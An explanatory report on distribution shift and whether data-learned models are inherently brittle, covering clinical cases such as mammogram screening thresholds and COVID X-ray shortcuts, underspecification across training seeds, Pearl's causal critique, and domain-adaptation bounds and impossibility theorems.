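# Are models learned from data inherently brittle when the data distribution changes?

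## What the claim says and the terms it uses

Distribution shift is a difference between the data a machine-learning model learned from and the data it receives in use. Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026) describe a case in *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*. In the winter of 2023–24, they ran Google's mammogram-reading system silently at 12 screening sites in London, using a decision threshold they had set on images from about 2016. At the two screening services covering those sites, the system marked 11.3% and 12.3% of women for recall for further tests, while the first human reader recalled 3.8% and 5.3%.

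Some researchers think that a model that learns only from observed relationships cannot avoid failing when the data distribution changes. They argue that such a model captures which inputs and outcomes occurred together in its training data but not the process that produced them, so it makes errors when that process changes. Other researchers think that better data, better training or regular updating can remove these failures. The two groups disagree partly about facts and partly about words, since "brittle", "fundamental" and "purely empirical" each have more than one meaning in the literature.

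### Training data, test data and shift

A supervised model learns from pairs, each with an input X, such as a mammogram, and a correct output Y, such as whether the woman had cancer. Developers usually train it by empirical risk minimisation, which means choosing the model f with the lowest average error on the n training pairs:

R̂(f) = (1/n) Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ)

Here ℓ measures how wrong a single prediction is. The developers' goal is a low average error over all future cases, R(f) = E[ℓ(f(X), Y)]. This average is taken over the data-generating distribution, the probability distribution from which the inputs and correct outputs come. Because a model can memorise its training pairs, developers hold some pairs back as test data and measure the error on those. This procedure relies on the assumption that training, test and future cases come from the same distribution. The textbook chapter *Environment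 and Distribution Shift* makes this its default assumption, and *Out of distribution learning in bioinformatics* notes that it frequently fails in real applications.

Testing on data held back from the same collection can reveal memorisation but not a shift. The textbook chapter gives a first-hand account of a start-up that was developing a blood test for a disease of older men. The company had samples from sick patients but found healthy older men hard to recruit, so it collected its healthy samples from university students. A classifier could separate the two groups almost perfectly, and any held-out portion of the same samples would have confirmed the result. But the groups differed in age, hormone levels, diet, alcohol consumption and many other ways unrelated to the disease, and those differences would not exist between real patients with and without it.

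The joint distribution of inputs X and outcomes Y factorises in two ways, P(X, Y) = P(X)P(Y|X) = P(Y)P(X|Y), and shifts are usually named for the factor that changes.

- Covariate shift is a change in the inputs P(X) with P(Y|X) fixed. *dashi* (2026), which describes a software library for characterising shifts in clinical data, gives a change in patient demographics as an example.
- Label shift is a change in the outcomes P(Y) with P(X|Y) fixed. Disease rates may differ between two hospitals while the symptoms look the same in both, as in *A Causal Framework for Mitigating Data Shifts in Healthcare* (2026).
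- Concept shift is a change in the rule P(Y|X) itself. If a hospital starts to treat patients earlier, fewer of them deteriorate at the same measurements, a case that *Multi-Modal FHIR Sensor Fusion for Real-Time Clinical Decision Support* describes for cardiac care.

These categories overlap. Suppose a test flags 90% of ill patients and wrongly flags 10% of healthy ones. If half the patients are ill, a patient who tests positive has a 90% chance of being ill. If only one in ten is ill, that chance falls to 50%, because true and false positives each make up 9% of all results. The disease produces the same signs in both groups, so this is a label shift, but it also changes P(Y|X). Real shifts also combine types, and *A Causal Framework for Mitigating Data Shifts in Healthcare* warns that a remedy designed for one pure type may not work on a mixture.

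In the London case, part of the gap between the system and the human readers came from the images and part from the readers. Kelly and colleagues list new equipment, a changing mix of patients and a change in the readers, who had become more specific (they recalled fewer healthy women). In the researchers' older data, the system recalled 10.9% of women whose images came from a newer machine, against 6.3% for an older machine from the same manufacturer.

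### Brittleness and the shift gap

A model's shift gap is its accuracy on its training distribution minus its accuracy after the distribution changes. If a model classifies 94% of scans correctly at the hospitals that supplied its training data and 79% at a new hospital, its shift gap is 15 percentage points. A second model that scores 80% and 77% has a gap of only 3 points but is less accurate at the new hospital, so a small gap alone is not a good reason to choose a model.

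The size of the measured drop in performance varies widely. *Assessing the generalizability of artificial intelligence in radiology* reviews six studies, and in all of them performance was worse outside the original setting. In one, specificity (the share of healthy patients whom the model correctly clears) fell from 94% to 70% when the researchers tested the model on older trauma patients, while sensitivity (the share of ill patients it catches) hardly changed. In another, accuracy across different hospitals fell from 92.3% to 91.1%, a drop so small that few users would call the model brittle.

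This report calls a model brittle if it performs well on the training distribution but much worse under a shift that the task's users would reasonably expect it to handle. *Artificial Adaptive Intelligence* (2026) uses the word more broadly, for any degradation when inputs depart from the training distribution. That definition would include the model that lost 1.2 points, and it makes the claim that learned models are brittle nearly impossible to refute. The London system is brittle even under the narrower definition, because a screening service would expect a mammogram reader to cope with a newer mammogram machine.

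The choice of measure matters as much as the definition. In London the system's AUC, the probability that it scores a breast with cancer above a breast without, was 0.98 both in the earlier data and in the new deployment. The system still ranked cases as well as before, but the threshold for turning a score into a recall no longer suited the data. After about two weeks Kelly and colleagues reset the threshold without changing the model's weights. Recall rates at the two services fell to 6.7% and 10%, compared with 4.7% for the first reader at both. This was a large improvement at one service and a partial one at the other. They expect threshold changes to compensate for moderate drift, but think that substantial changes in how clinics acquire images may require retraining.

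A change in a model's output does not by itself show a shift gap. Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, found that the share of patients who triggered alerts from a widely used sepsis model rose from 9% to 21% as COVID-19 arrived. The University of Michigan paused the alerts after nurses complained that there were too many. But the hospitals had cancelled elective surgery and the remaining patients were sicker, so many of the extra alerts may have been correct. Wong and colleagues did not measure accuracy, so we don't know how much of the increase was error.

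### Who holds the claim

The best-known version comes from Judea Pearl, a computer scientist who developed much of the modern mathematics of cause and effect. In *The Seven Tools of Causal Inference, with Reflections on Machine Learning*, Pearl (2019) writes that a system that has learned only associations cannot reason about actions that are new to it, about experiments or about what causes what. He places questions about interventions (outside changes to part of the data-generating process, written do(X = x)) on a higher level than questions about associations. For instance, sales records show how many customers bought at each past price, but not what would happen if the shop doubled its price, because past price rises took place under other market conditions. Passive observation cannot supply the answer "regardless of how big the data". He adds in a footnote that a cleverer training objective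 does not help either, as long as the system optimises some property of the observed data and refers to nothing outside them.

Pearl writes that the problem of robustness to distribution shift, "in its broadest form, requires a causal model of the environment", because several different changes can alter the associations in the same way, and one cannot tell from the associations alone which change occurred. In his conclusion, though, he exempts prediction, diagnosis (which includes reading a mammogram) and recognition from the theoretical limits, since interventions play a secondary role in these tasks. The two passages are compatible if the exemption covers diagnosis under stable conditions and a causal model becomes necessary when conditions change, but Pearl does not say this explicitly. Writers who cite him for a general verdict on machine learning tend to omit the exemption.

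Fokoué (2026) goes further in *Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence*, writing that AI systems without causal grounding are "powerful in familiar domains, brittle under distribution shift". He offers a theorem that any guarantee of performance across environments (settings such as hospitals or regions, each with its own data distribution) presupposes causal structure. He also holds that larger models, more data and refined architectures will not solve the problem.

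Milder claims are common in medicine. The review *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare* describes deterioration in new settings as an expected consequence of distribution shift, not an exceptional failure of AI. Someone can accept this and still believe that the deterioration can be repaired.

### Three meanings of "fundamental"

Writers who call the brittleness fundamental, or structural, may have any of three claims in mind.

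- The no-guarantee claim: no method that uses training data alone comes with a guarantee of doing well under every shift.
- The comparative claim: models learned from observed relationships lose more under a shift than models built on causal or physical mechanisms.
- The persistence claim: the loss under shift remains however much data, variety, scale or updating developers add.

*SKG* (2026) uses the word in the no-guarantee sense when it names "no extrapolation guarantee" as the fundamental limitation of data-driven methods. The textbook chapter *Environment and Distribution Shift* gives the simplest case. Suppose a model distinguishes cats from dogs, and then the two labels are swapped while the pictures stay the same. No method can detect the swap from the pictures alone. A guarantee therefore requires some assumption about how the new distribution relates to the old one.

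The comparative claim requires an alternative to learned models. *SKG* proposes systems that receive laws in advance and use data only as instances of those laws. In a simulation, Fokoué reversed the sign of one spurious relationship between training and test. The squared error of an ordinary learned predictor grew by a factor of about 18, while that of a causally adjusted predictor grew by a factor of 1.06. The gap did not shrink with sample size. However, only the adjusted predictor had access to the common cause behind the spurious relationship, so the simulation measures the value of knowing the right variable more than the value of causal method. Causal models can also fail. Pearl warns that substantial errors may result if the true structure differs from the assumed one and the data fit both equally well.

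*Artificial Adaptive Intelligence* states the persistence claim plainly, saying that a larger narrow system is still brittle "in the same structural sense". It grants that the system may be brittle in fewer places, which a user who cares about the size of the loss would count as progress. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) argues that human intelligence and its environment are non-ergodic, meaning roughly that their past does not yield a representative sample of their future. It concludes that for data of human origin, the training and deployment distributions will always differ. Even if that is right, the size of the resulting loss remains an open question.

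Field evidence can seem to support the persistence claim more strongly than it does. Kopanitsa (2026), in *Validation is not enough*, followed four clinical AI systems after deployment and found that validation performance did not remain stable in any of them. Decline was associated more with changes in how and when staff recorded data than with changes in the patients, and Kopanitsa concludes that fragility "can be a structural property" of such systems. But the study excluded any system that was retrained or had its threshold changed. It therefore shows loss of performance only in models that nobody updated, which opponents of the persistence claim would also predict.

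An invented example shows that the first claim can be true while the other two are false. A laboratory records positive test results as 1 and negative results as 0. Half the patients have the disease, the test is right 95% of the time for both ill and healthy patients, and a model trained on past records learns to predict disease from a 1. Then a software update swaps the two codes. Half the results are still 1s, so the change can't be detected from the inputs alone, and the model's accuracy falls from 95% to 5%. No training method could have guaranteed against this using only the old records. But a mechanistic model that engineers built from the biology of the disease and that uses the same field also falls from 95% to 5%, so the learned model loses no more than the mechanistic one. The loss also doesn't persist, because a few dozen patients with known diagnoses after the update are enough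 to relearn the code and restore 95% accuracy.

The example has a shift gap of 90 points but arguably no brittleness, since no user would expect a system to keep working after an unannounced reversal of its input codes. An impossibility proof that covers every conceivable shift includes many like this one. Anyone who infers brittleness from the no-guarantee claim must therefore also show that the shifts that make a model fail are among those its users care about.

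### What counts as purely empirical

A purely empirical system makes predictions using only relationships observed in data, with no mechanism built in by its designers. A regression that predicts readmission from hospital records is a clear example. The analyst chooses the variables and the form of the equation, but the equation does not describe how a disease develops or what a treatment does.

A language model that has learned from physics textbooks is harder to classify. Its designers built in no physics, and it is trained only to predict text from text. But the text contains Newton's laws, reports of controlled experiments and explanations of what would have happened otherwise. Mackenzie (2023) interviewed Pearl about ChatGPT and GPT-4 in *Judea Pearl, AI, and Causality*. Pearl said he had to reconsider his proof because he had not allowed for training text that itself contains causal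 information. He said the restriction that observational data cannot answer questions about interventions no longer applied when the data are text. He had given ChatGPT a puzzle about a prisoner and two riflemen, either of whose shots would kill, and asked whether the prisoner would have lived if one had held his fire. After some prompting, it gave an answer he graded A+. He added that ChatGPT has no causal model of its own, and that it would need prompting from scratch to solve a problem about inoculations with the same structure.

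Fokoué, writing three years later, keeps language models on the lowest level and attributes any apparent causal reasoning to regularities in the training data. Pearl's revised view is that such regularities are indeed the source, but that they can carry causal knowledge. Wu and Yu, in *Large Language Models and the Ladder of Causation*, hold that models such as GPT-4 refute Pearl's original critique of AI but that his theory of causal models is still valuable. Kıcıman, Ness and colleagues, in *Causal Reasoning and Large Language Models*, found that models of that generation, now well behind the most capable ones, produced correct causal arguments with high probability across a wide range of tasks. That finding concerns the text the models generate and does not establish whether they would remain accurate if the data distribution changed.

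An agent that acts and sees the results is a doubtful case for a different reason, because its data record its own interventions. Pearl told Mackenzie that reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from the rewards its actions bring, stands at "level one and three-fourths". A chess program can learn from many games that one move leads to checkmate more often than another. In his view, it cannot infer anything from this about a third move it has never tried, or about the joint effect of two actions it has tried only separately. The forum essay *At 87, Pearl is still able to change his mind* argues, more optimistically, that a powerful enough learner can learn causality from records of other agents' decisions and outcomes, from its own actions, or from abstract descriptions of cause and effect.

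The two doubtful cases, the language model and the acting agent, literally meet the definition because their designers supplied no mechanism of the domain. But Pearl's 2019 argument assumes that the data contain only passive observations, which is not true of either case. His argument therefore applies fully to the regression on hospital records. How far it applies to a language model or an acting agent depends on what information about interventions their data contain and how much of it they have learned to use.

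## How a model comes to rely on relationships that do not last

A regression on hospital records and most neural networks can learn by empirical risk minimisation, in which the only goal is to reduce the average error on the training data. A typical training program starts with random weights, the adjustable numbers in the model. It makes predictions for a batch of training pairs, measures the error, and calculates whether a small increase in each weight would raise or lower that error. Then it moves each weight slightly in the direction that lowers the error, and repeats the cycle many thousands of times. A weight grows if the input it multiplies helps to predict the training labels. The calculation does not depend on why the input and the label go together, or on whether they will still do so next year.

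A shortcut is a relationship that predicts well in the training data but does not hold after a shift. *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP* (2026) gives a typical case from radiology. Doctors often treat a pneumothorax, or collapsed lung, by inserting a chest drain, so many of the X-rays labelled as pneumothorax also show a drain. A model that recognises the drain scores well on these X-rays, but it is least useful for untreated patients, who are the ones who need the diagnosis.

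### A worked example

Suppose a model has to predict a yes/no label from two yes/no features, and half of the labels are yes. The stable feature agrees with the label in 75% of cases in every environment. The unstable feature agrees with it in 90% of cases in training and in 10% after a shift. The features are independent given the label, so among cases with the same label, one feature carries no information about the other. In 1,000 cases, the expected counts are:

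| | Training | After the shift |
|---|---|---|
| Both features agree with the label | 675 | 75 |
| Only the stable feature agrees | 75 | 675 |
| Only the unstable feature agrees | 225 | 25 |
| Neither feature agrees | 25 | 225 |
| **Correct when following the stable feature** | **750** | **750** |
| **Correct when following the unstable feature** | **900** | **100** |

Combining the features does not raise the training accuracy above 90%. They conflict in 300 of the training cases, and the unstable feature is right in 225 of those. The most accurate rule therefore follows the unstable feature in every conflict, which is the same as always following it.

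A logistic regression learns this rule in small steps. If yes is coded as +1 and no as −1, the model's score is w₁ × (stable feature) + w₂ × (unstable feature), and a positive score means yes. If both weights start at zero, the first step changes each in proportion to the average product of its feature and the label. That average is 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.5 for the stable feature and 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 for the unstable one, so w₂ grows faster. With enough data, the weights settle at w₁ = ln(0.75/0.25) ≈ 1.1 and w₂ = ln(0.9/0.1) ≈ 2.2. Because w₂ is exactly twice w₁, the unstable feature always determines the sign of the score.

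After the shift, accuracy falls from 90% to 10%, a shift gap of 80 percentage points. The average probability the model assigns to its answer falls only from 90% to 81%, because it is 96% when the features agree and still 75% when they conflict.

Neither held-out data nor a larger sample corrects the choice. On test data from the training distribution, the shortcut scores 90% and the stable feature 75%, so a developer who compares the two models will pick the one that uses the shortcut. More records of the same kind bring the estimates closer to 90% and 75% and make the wrong choice more certain. In this example, Fokoué is right that a model fitted in this way has "no incentive" to separate causal from spurious features within a single training environment.

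But relying on the shortcut is wrong only if the shift is large. If the unstable feature's agreement with the label falls from 90% to 80%, the shortcut model is still 5 points more accurate than the stable one, and it falls behind only when agreement drops below 75%. A developer who expects either no shift or the full reversal, and who wants the best average accuracy, should drop the shortcut only if the probability p of reversal exceeds about 19%, since 0.9 − 0.8p equals 0.75 at p = 0.1875. Fokoué's theorem that predictors using spurious features fail is consistent with this calculation because it is about the worst environment in the set, and it matters most to users who cannot accept failure there.

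In this example, the features conflict in 30% of cases before the shift and 70% after. Someone monitoring the inputs could detect the change but couldn't tell which feature had become less reliable, because the same 70% would appear if the unstable feature had stayed at 90% and the "stable" one had dropped to 25%. Proofs that no learner can be guaranteed to perform well under every shift rest on ambiguities of this kind. Training across several environments is meant to resolve them by showing which relationship varies.

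### Shortcuts in chest X-rays

In the first year of the COVID-19 pandemic, several groups reported neural networks that detected the disease in chest X-rays with high accuracy. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) rebuilt such a system in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*. As in the published work, their negative images came from one American hospital (112,120 X-rays), and their positive images came from a repository of 408 X-rays gathered by its curators from journal figures and websites. Any difference between the two sources, such as the style of the lettering, therefore predicted the diagnosis almost perfectly. They assembled a second dataset from the Valencia region of Spain, where they expected positive and negative images to be more alike.

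DeGrave and colleagues trained networks on each of two datasets and tested them on both. The networks' AUC was above 0.99 on held-out images from the dataset they were trained on, but only 0.70 or 0.76 on the other, depending on which dataset was used for training. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, so the networks lost roughly half of their advantage over chance.

To find out why AUC fell, the researchers altered individual images. Radiographers put a small letter on an X-ray to show which side of the body is which, and the style of the letter differed between the sources. When the researchers pasted the letter from a positive image onto a negative one, the network's estimated probability of COVID-19 rose from about one in a million to about one half. Only about 4 in 1,000 random patches of the same size raised it more. The opposite swap lowered the estimate for the positive image but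 left it near 99%, so the letter was not the only cue. Moving a patient's shoulders to the top of the frame also raised the estimate. These edits show that the networks used the cues in those images, but a handful of edited images cannot show how much of the overall accuracy depended on each cue.

DeGrave and colleagues tested two other explanations. Simpler models, including a logistic regression on features from a pretrained network, had the same shift gap, so the size of the network did not cause it. The gap also remained when they counted an image as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19 in it, so a difference in what the labels meant is an unlikely cause.

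How far this result generalises depends on the data. In an announcement by the University of Washington's Allen School (2021), Janizek called the design of the first dataset "worst-case confounding" and said that correction methods for weaker associations do not work when the association is perfect. Someone could therefore blame careless data collection rather than the learning method. The Spanish dataset weakens that argument but doesn't refute it, because its positive images came from several hospitals and its negative images from one, in different years. About 58% of the positive images were front-to-back views, compared with about 5% of the negative ones. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* supports the case for better collection. It reports a search of four COVID-19 datasets for differences in sharpness and contrast that could reveal the label. The search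 found such differences in a dataset assembled by computer scientists but in none of the three curated by medical professionals, although it did not cover every possible shortcut.

Testing at a second hospital can also miss a shortcut. DeGrave and colleagues found that networks could recognise a patient's sex and the direction of the X-ray beam just as well in unfamiliar hospitals. If either is associated with COVID-19 at both hospitals, the shortcut raises accuracy at both, and no gap appears between them. In the worked example's terms, the relationship has not yet fallen below its break-even point. The researchers concluded that only a minority of their networks' performance came from signs of the disease.

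Recent studies find the same behaviour in newer kinds of model. Janizek, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Visual concept ranking uncovers medical shortcuts used by large multimodal models*, examined OpenFlamingo, a family of open models that take images and text and produce text. Dermatologists often mark a suspicious lesion with blue or purple ink before a biopsy. When the researchers added such marks to pictures of plain skin, a model with about 3 billion parameters gave a higher probability of malignancy. When the prompt included a few worked examples, the marks still affected its answers on darker skin but no longer on lighter skin. On chest X-rays, the wiring of medical devices ranked among the visual concepts that most affected whether a model called an image abnormal.

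Janizek and colleagues measured how much models rely on a cue, not how much accuracy they lose when it disappears. Their method needs access to a model's internal activations, so they could not apply it to commercial systems, and OpenFlamingo is far behind the best of those. *RoentMod* (2025) introduces a tool that inserts a disease into an existing X-ray. Tests with the tool indicate a different kind of shortcut, in which leading models trained to detect many conditions may use one condition as evidence for another because the two tend to occur together in patients. *Spurious Attention Heads in Vision Transformers* (2026) examines two questions that DeGrave and colleagues left open: which internal components of a network carry the shortcut, and whether removing them would help or just lower performance.

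### Identical training, different models

In the worked example, every training run with enough data reaches the same solution because the unstable feature is the better predictor in training. Suppose instead that, in the training data, both features agree with the label in 90% of cases and always agree with each other. Any division of weight between them then fits the data equally well. Each training step changes both weights by the same amount, so the weight that starts larger ends larger. If the distribution then shifts so that the stable feature still agrees with the label in 90% of cases but the unstable one agrees in only 10%, the model follows whichever feature has the larger weight. About half of all training runs would score 90% and half 10%, depending only on the random starting weights, although all of them would score 90% on test data from the training distribution.

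D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure underspecified when it can return many models that do equally well on held-out data from the training distribution. They contrast this with structural failure, as in the 75/90/10 example, where the model with the highest training accuracy has to use the shortcut. A developer can avoid a structural failure only by accepting lower training accuracy or changing the data, but when training is underspecified, there may be a model that stays accurate after the shift with no loss of training accuracy.

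Genetics offers a real example of coinciding features. Some genetic variants almost always occur together, so an analyst who predicts a trait from DNA can use any one of them to represent the group. D'Amour and colleagues built 1,000 predictors of pressure inside the eye that differed only in these choices. The predictors performed about equally well on British participants in a large health database, but their performance varied far more on participants classed as non-British. The rank correlation between performance in the two groups was only 0.135, so picking the best predictor for British participants was little help in finding a good one for non-British participants.

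One study trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a neural network that was then a standard image classifier, on ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs. The copies differed only in their random seed, which sets the initial weights and other chance elements of training. On ordinary test images, they averaged 75.9% accuracy with a standard deviation of 0.1 points. On heavily pixelated versions of the same images, they averaged 19.7% with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. Accuracy on ordinary images did not reliably predict which copies would do better on altered ones.

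These numbers are evidence of underspecification, but most of the loss on this benchmark was common to all seeds. The average copy lost 56 points to pixelation, and a copy two standard deviations above the average would still get only about a quarter of the images right. A larger network that had first learned from about 300 million images averaged 55.5% on the pixelated images, a much smaller loss. Its copies still varied more on altered images than on ordinary ones. In language, the seed directly affected how much a model relied on a shortcut. D'Amour and colleagues produced 100 versions of BERT, an early language model, that scored between 0.87 and 0.90 on judging whether two sentences mean the same. Across these versions, the correlation between the model's gender associations for occupations and the actual share of women in those jobs ranged from 0.3 to 0.7.

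Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and Parthasarathy (2026), in *Fairness Beyond a Single Run*, found the same pattern in a recent speech recogniser built on a language model with 2 billion parameters. They adapted it six times to 460 hours of audiobook recordings, starting from the same weights and changing only the random seed, which mainly affected the order of the data. The six versions' error rates differed by at most 0.04 percentage points on held-out audiobooks. On Common Voice, a different collection of recordings, they differed by up to 8.57 points, and the version with the lowest audiobook error had the highest error. Common Voice is also harder, which explains part of the wider spread, but Ginjala and colleagues attribute most of it to the change of domain. With a model of 8 billion parameters and three seeds, the spread was 0.06 points on audiobooks and 2.66 points on Common Voice.

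They also varied the training data, which bears on the persistence claim. They mainly studied how unequally the recogniser treats demographic groups, and with 460 hours of recordings, the seed affected most measures of this more than a deliberate change in the model's design did. Increasing the training data from 100 to 460 hours of similarly clean recordings had increased the variation between seeds by a factor of 1.37. Adding more varied recordings, for a total of 960 hours, reduced the seed's influence but did not remove it. The experiment suggests that variety matters more than volume, but another comparison, meant to separate their effects, was inconclusive.

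Scale may reduce underspecification in language models. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, measured how much models trained with different seeds disagreed about the probability of the next word. After a period of divergence, larger models came to agree more closely again late in training, but smaller ones never did. This is evidence that arbitrary differences between models need not survive at every scale. However, models can agree without being accurate, and if they all rely on the same shortcut, they would all fail when it stops working.

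Removing a possible shortcut sometimes reduces a model's performance only slightly. *Adaptation of Foundation Models in Medical Image Analysis* (2026) describes an experiment by Zhang on UNI, a model for microscope images of tissue. Zhang adjusted the model's features so that a classifier could no longer easily identify which hospital an image came from. The AUC for identifying the hospital fell from 0.948 to 0.579, while the AUC for detecting disease fell only from 0.982 to 0.961. According to the review, however, a model may encode the hospital without relying on it. Hospitals also differ in how ill their patients are, so the adjustment can remove useful medical information.

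Models with a built-in mechanism can also be underspecified, which complicates the comparative claim. D'Amour and colleagues give the example of a standard epidemic model in which each infected person infects others at a rate β and stays infectious for D days on average. Early in an outbreak, when almost everyone is still susceptible, cases grow at the rate β − 1/D, so forecasters can estimate only that difference from case counts. For instance, β = 0.25 with D = 10 and β = 0.65 with D = 2 both give growth of 0.15 per day and fit the early data equally well. But the first pair implies that about 23% of the population will be infected at the peak, and the second about 3%. Although the equations are correct in both cases, the forecaster needs outside information, such as clinical measurements of how long patients remain infectious, to choose between the two pairs.

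## Proofs that no learner can be guaranteed to survive every shift

The two pairs of epidemic parameters fit the early case counts equally well but implied very different peaks. Similarly, the simplest proof that no learner can be guaranteed to survive every shift describes two worlds that a learner cannot tell apart during training but that require opposite answers after the shift.

### Two worlds with the same training data

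Suppose a hospital trains a diagnostic model on adults only and then begins to treat children, who make up a share p of its future patients. In world A, some rule determines from a child's measurements whether the child is ill. In world B, the opposite rule holds, so every child who would be ill in world A is healthy, and vice versa. Adults are the same in both worlds.

The training data are then identical in both worlds, so a learner produces the same model in both. For each child, the model's answer is right in one world and wrong in the other. Its errors on children, as a share of all future patients, therefore add up to p across the two worlds, so in at least one world it errs on at least p/2 of all future patients. If p = 0.2, that is at least 10%, however many adults the training data contain.

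*From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026) proves this for any region of inputs that has probability zero in training and positive probability in use. The proof does not depend on how the learner works. Unlabelled records of children do not help, because they are also the same in both worlds. A learner that tosses a coin for each child has an expected error of p/2 in both worlds, while a learner that commits to one of the two rules has zero error in one world and an error of p in the other.

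The floor can also be higher than the share of unfamiliar cases. If the rule may change for adults too, as with the swapped cat and dog labels, then p = 1 and the floor is 50%. Zhao concludes that theorists should state, test and exploit assumptions about the shift rather than look for one algorithm that withstands every shift.

Covariate shift and concept shift also become indistinguishable in regions where the training distribution has no cases. *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (Chen and Xia, 2026) points out that the training distribution's rule P(Y|X) can take any value there. If the training distribution includes no children, nobody can estimate from data whether the rule for them has changed.

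### A bound on the error after a shift

If the new distribution is close enough to the old one, a guarantee is possible. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, consider a spam filter that developers train on one group of users (the source) and apply to a new user (the target). They prove that every rule h in the class from which the learner chooses satisfies

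ε_T(h) ≤ ε_S(h) + ½d + λ

Here ε_S(h) and ε_T(h) are the rule's error rates on the source and the target. The distance d depends only on the inputs. Any two rules in the class disagree on some share of inputs, and that share can differ between the source and the target. The largest such difference, over all pairs of rules, is ½d. The last term, λ, is the best joint error, the lowest sum of source and target error that any single rule in the class achieves.

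The proof takes three steps. Let h* be the rule with the best joint error.

1. On the target, h is wrong at most as often as h* is wrong plus the share of cases on which h and h* disagree.
2. That share is at most ½d larger on the target than on the source.
3. On the source, h and h* can disagree only where at least one of them is wrong, so they disagree on at most the sum of their source errors.

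Adding these up gives the source error of h, plus ½d, plus λ, which is the sum of the two errors of h*. Suppose a filter has a source error of 4%, ½d is 6%, and the best shared filter has errors of 2% on the source and 3% on the target. Then the first filter's error for the new user is at most 4 + 6 + 5 = 15%.

Developers can estimate the distance without target labels by training a classifier to tell source inputs from target inputs. The worse it does, the smaller the distance. But they cannot estimate λ this way, because it depends on the target labels. They have to assume that some rule in the class works for both groups, which is reasonable for spam if users mostly agree on what spam is.

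The bound limits the error after a shift but is a poor guide to which rule to choose. In the earlier example with a stable and an unstable feature, suppose the class contains only two rules, "follow the stable feature" and "follow the unstable feature" (the shortcut). They disagree on 30% of cases in training and 70% after the shift, so ½d is 40%. The stable feature has the lowest joint error, 25% + 25%, so λ is 50%. For the shortcut, the bound is 10% + 40% + 50% = 100%, and the true error is 90%. For the stable feature, the bound is 25% + 40% + 50% = 115%, which is no limit, while the true error is 25%. Since ½d and λ are the same for every rule in the class, the rule with the lowest bound is always the one with the lowest training error, which here is the shortcut.

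Ben-David and colleagues also analyse a learner that has a few target labels and minimises a weighted average of its source and target errors, with weight α on the target. This average differs from the true target error by at most (1 − α)(½d + λ). In the spam example, α = 0.5 reduces the maximum difference from 11 points to 5.5. A large α makes the average noisier, because it then depends mostly on a handful of target labels. In their experiments on sentiment classification, an intermediate weight worked better than using only source labels, only target labels, or all labels equally.

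### Which assumptions are enough

The bound gives a guarantee without any target labels if both the distance and the best joint error are small. *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* (Ben-David et al., 2010) examines whether a learner could succeed under weaker assumptions. The learner receives any number of labelled source cases and unlabelled target cases. The paper considers three assumptions: a small distance between the input distributions, a rule in the class with low error on both distributions, and covariate shift, in which P(Y|X) stays fixed.

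| Assumptions that hold | Is a guarantee possible without target labels? |
|---|---|
| Small distance and a good shared rule | Yes |
| Small distance and covariate shift | No |
| Good shared rule and covariate shift | No |

For every learner and all sample sizes, some labelling of the target cases satisfies the two assumptions but gives the learner a target error of at least 50%, with probability at least one half. Much of the research on adaptation assumes covariate shift, but that assumption can't replace either of the other two, and it is redundant when both hold.

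An example with points on a line shows why a small distance and covariate shift are not enough. Along the line, n target points, all labelled 1, alternate with n source points, all labelled 0, starting with a target point. The learner may use any threshold rule, which assigns 1 to everything left of some position and 0 to everything else.

Two threshold rules disagree only on the stretch between their thresholds. Because the points alternate, the numbers of source and target points in any stretch differ by at most one. The shares therefore differ by at most 1/n, and the distance is d = 2/n. Covariate shift also holds, because no position appears in both groups, so none changes its label.

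A threshold rule with no training error must label every source point 0, so its threshold cannot lie to the right of the first source point. Only one target point lies to the left of that source point, so the rule is wrong on at least n − 1 of the n target points, an error of at least 1 − 1/n. With 100 points of each kind, the distance is only 0.02 and the training error is zero, but the target error is at least 99%.

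This example violates the assumption that a single rule can do well on both source and target. Moving the threshold right past one more source point and one more target point adds one source error for every target error it removes, so the best joint error stays at 1 − 1/n. The bound is then 0 + 1/n + (1 − 1/n) = 100%, almost exactly the actual error.

A learner with a richer class of rules could represent the alternating labels, but nothing in the training data would favor them. In another world with the same training data, all target points have the label 0, and the threshold rule with no training error labels them all correctly. Ben-David and colleagues prove their theorem with this two-worlds argument, using p = 1.

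The example looks contrived because neighbouring points always have opposite labels, but it shows how weak the covariate shift assumption is. No two X-rays are identical, so assuming that identical X-rays still get the same diagnosis hardly restricts the new data unless similar X-rays also tend to get similar diagnoses. Chen and Xia account for this by defining concept shift in terms of nearby cases. They pair each target case with nearby source cases and measure how much the labels differ within the pairs. For the alternating points, every pair joins a 0 with a 1, so concept shift is as large as possible by this measure, but zero under the usual definition. Calculating the measure requires target labels, so it is easier to use it to explain a failure than to rule one out in advance.

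A common remedy called reweighting can fail under the other impossible combination, a good shared rule with covariate shift. Reweighting counts a training case more heavily if it resembles the unlabelled target cases, and this does help in some situations. Suppose the source inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, with label 1 below 0.7, label 0 from 0.7 to 0.9, and label 1 above 0.9. All target inputs lie above 0.9. Among rules that assign label 1 below a threshold and label 0 above it, the one with the lowest training error has its threshold at 0.7, so it labels every target case 0. After reweighting, the learner uses only source cases above 0.9 and labels every target case 1, which is correct because covariate shift leaves the relation between inputs and labels unchanged.

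Reweighting removes all the errors if the target labels follow the source rule, but it is wrong every time if they are the opposite. Ordinary training does the reverse. The learner's data are the same in both cases. In each, some threshold has no target error and a source error of at most 20%, and narrower intervals make that source error as small as one likes. The second case violates the covariate shift assumption, but Ben-David and colleagues fix this by alternating source and target points above 0.9, so that again no position belongs to both.

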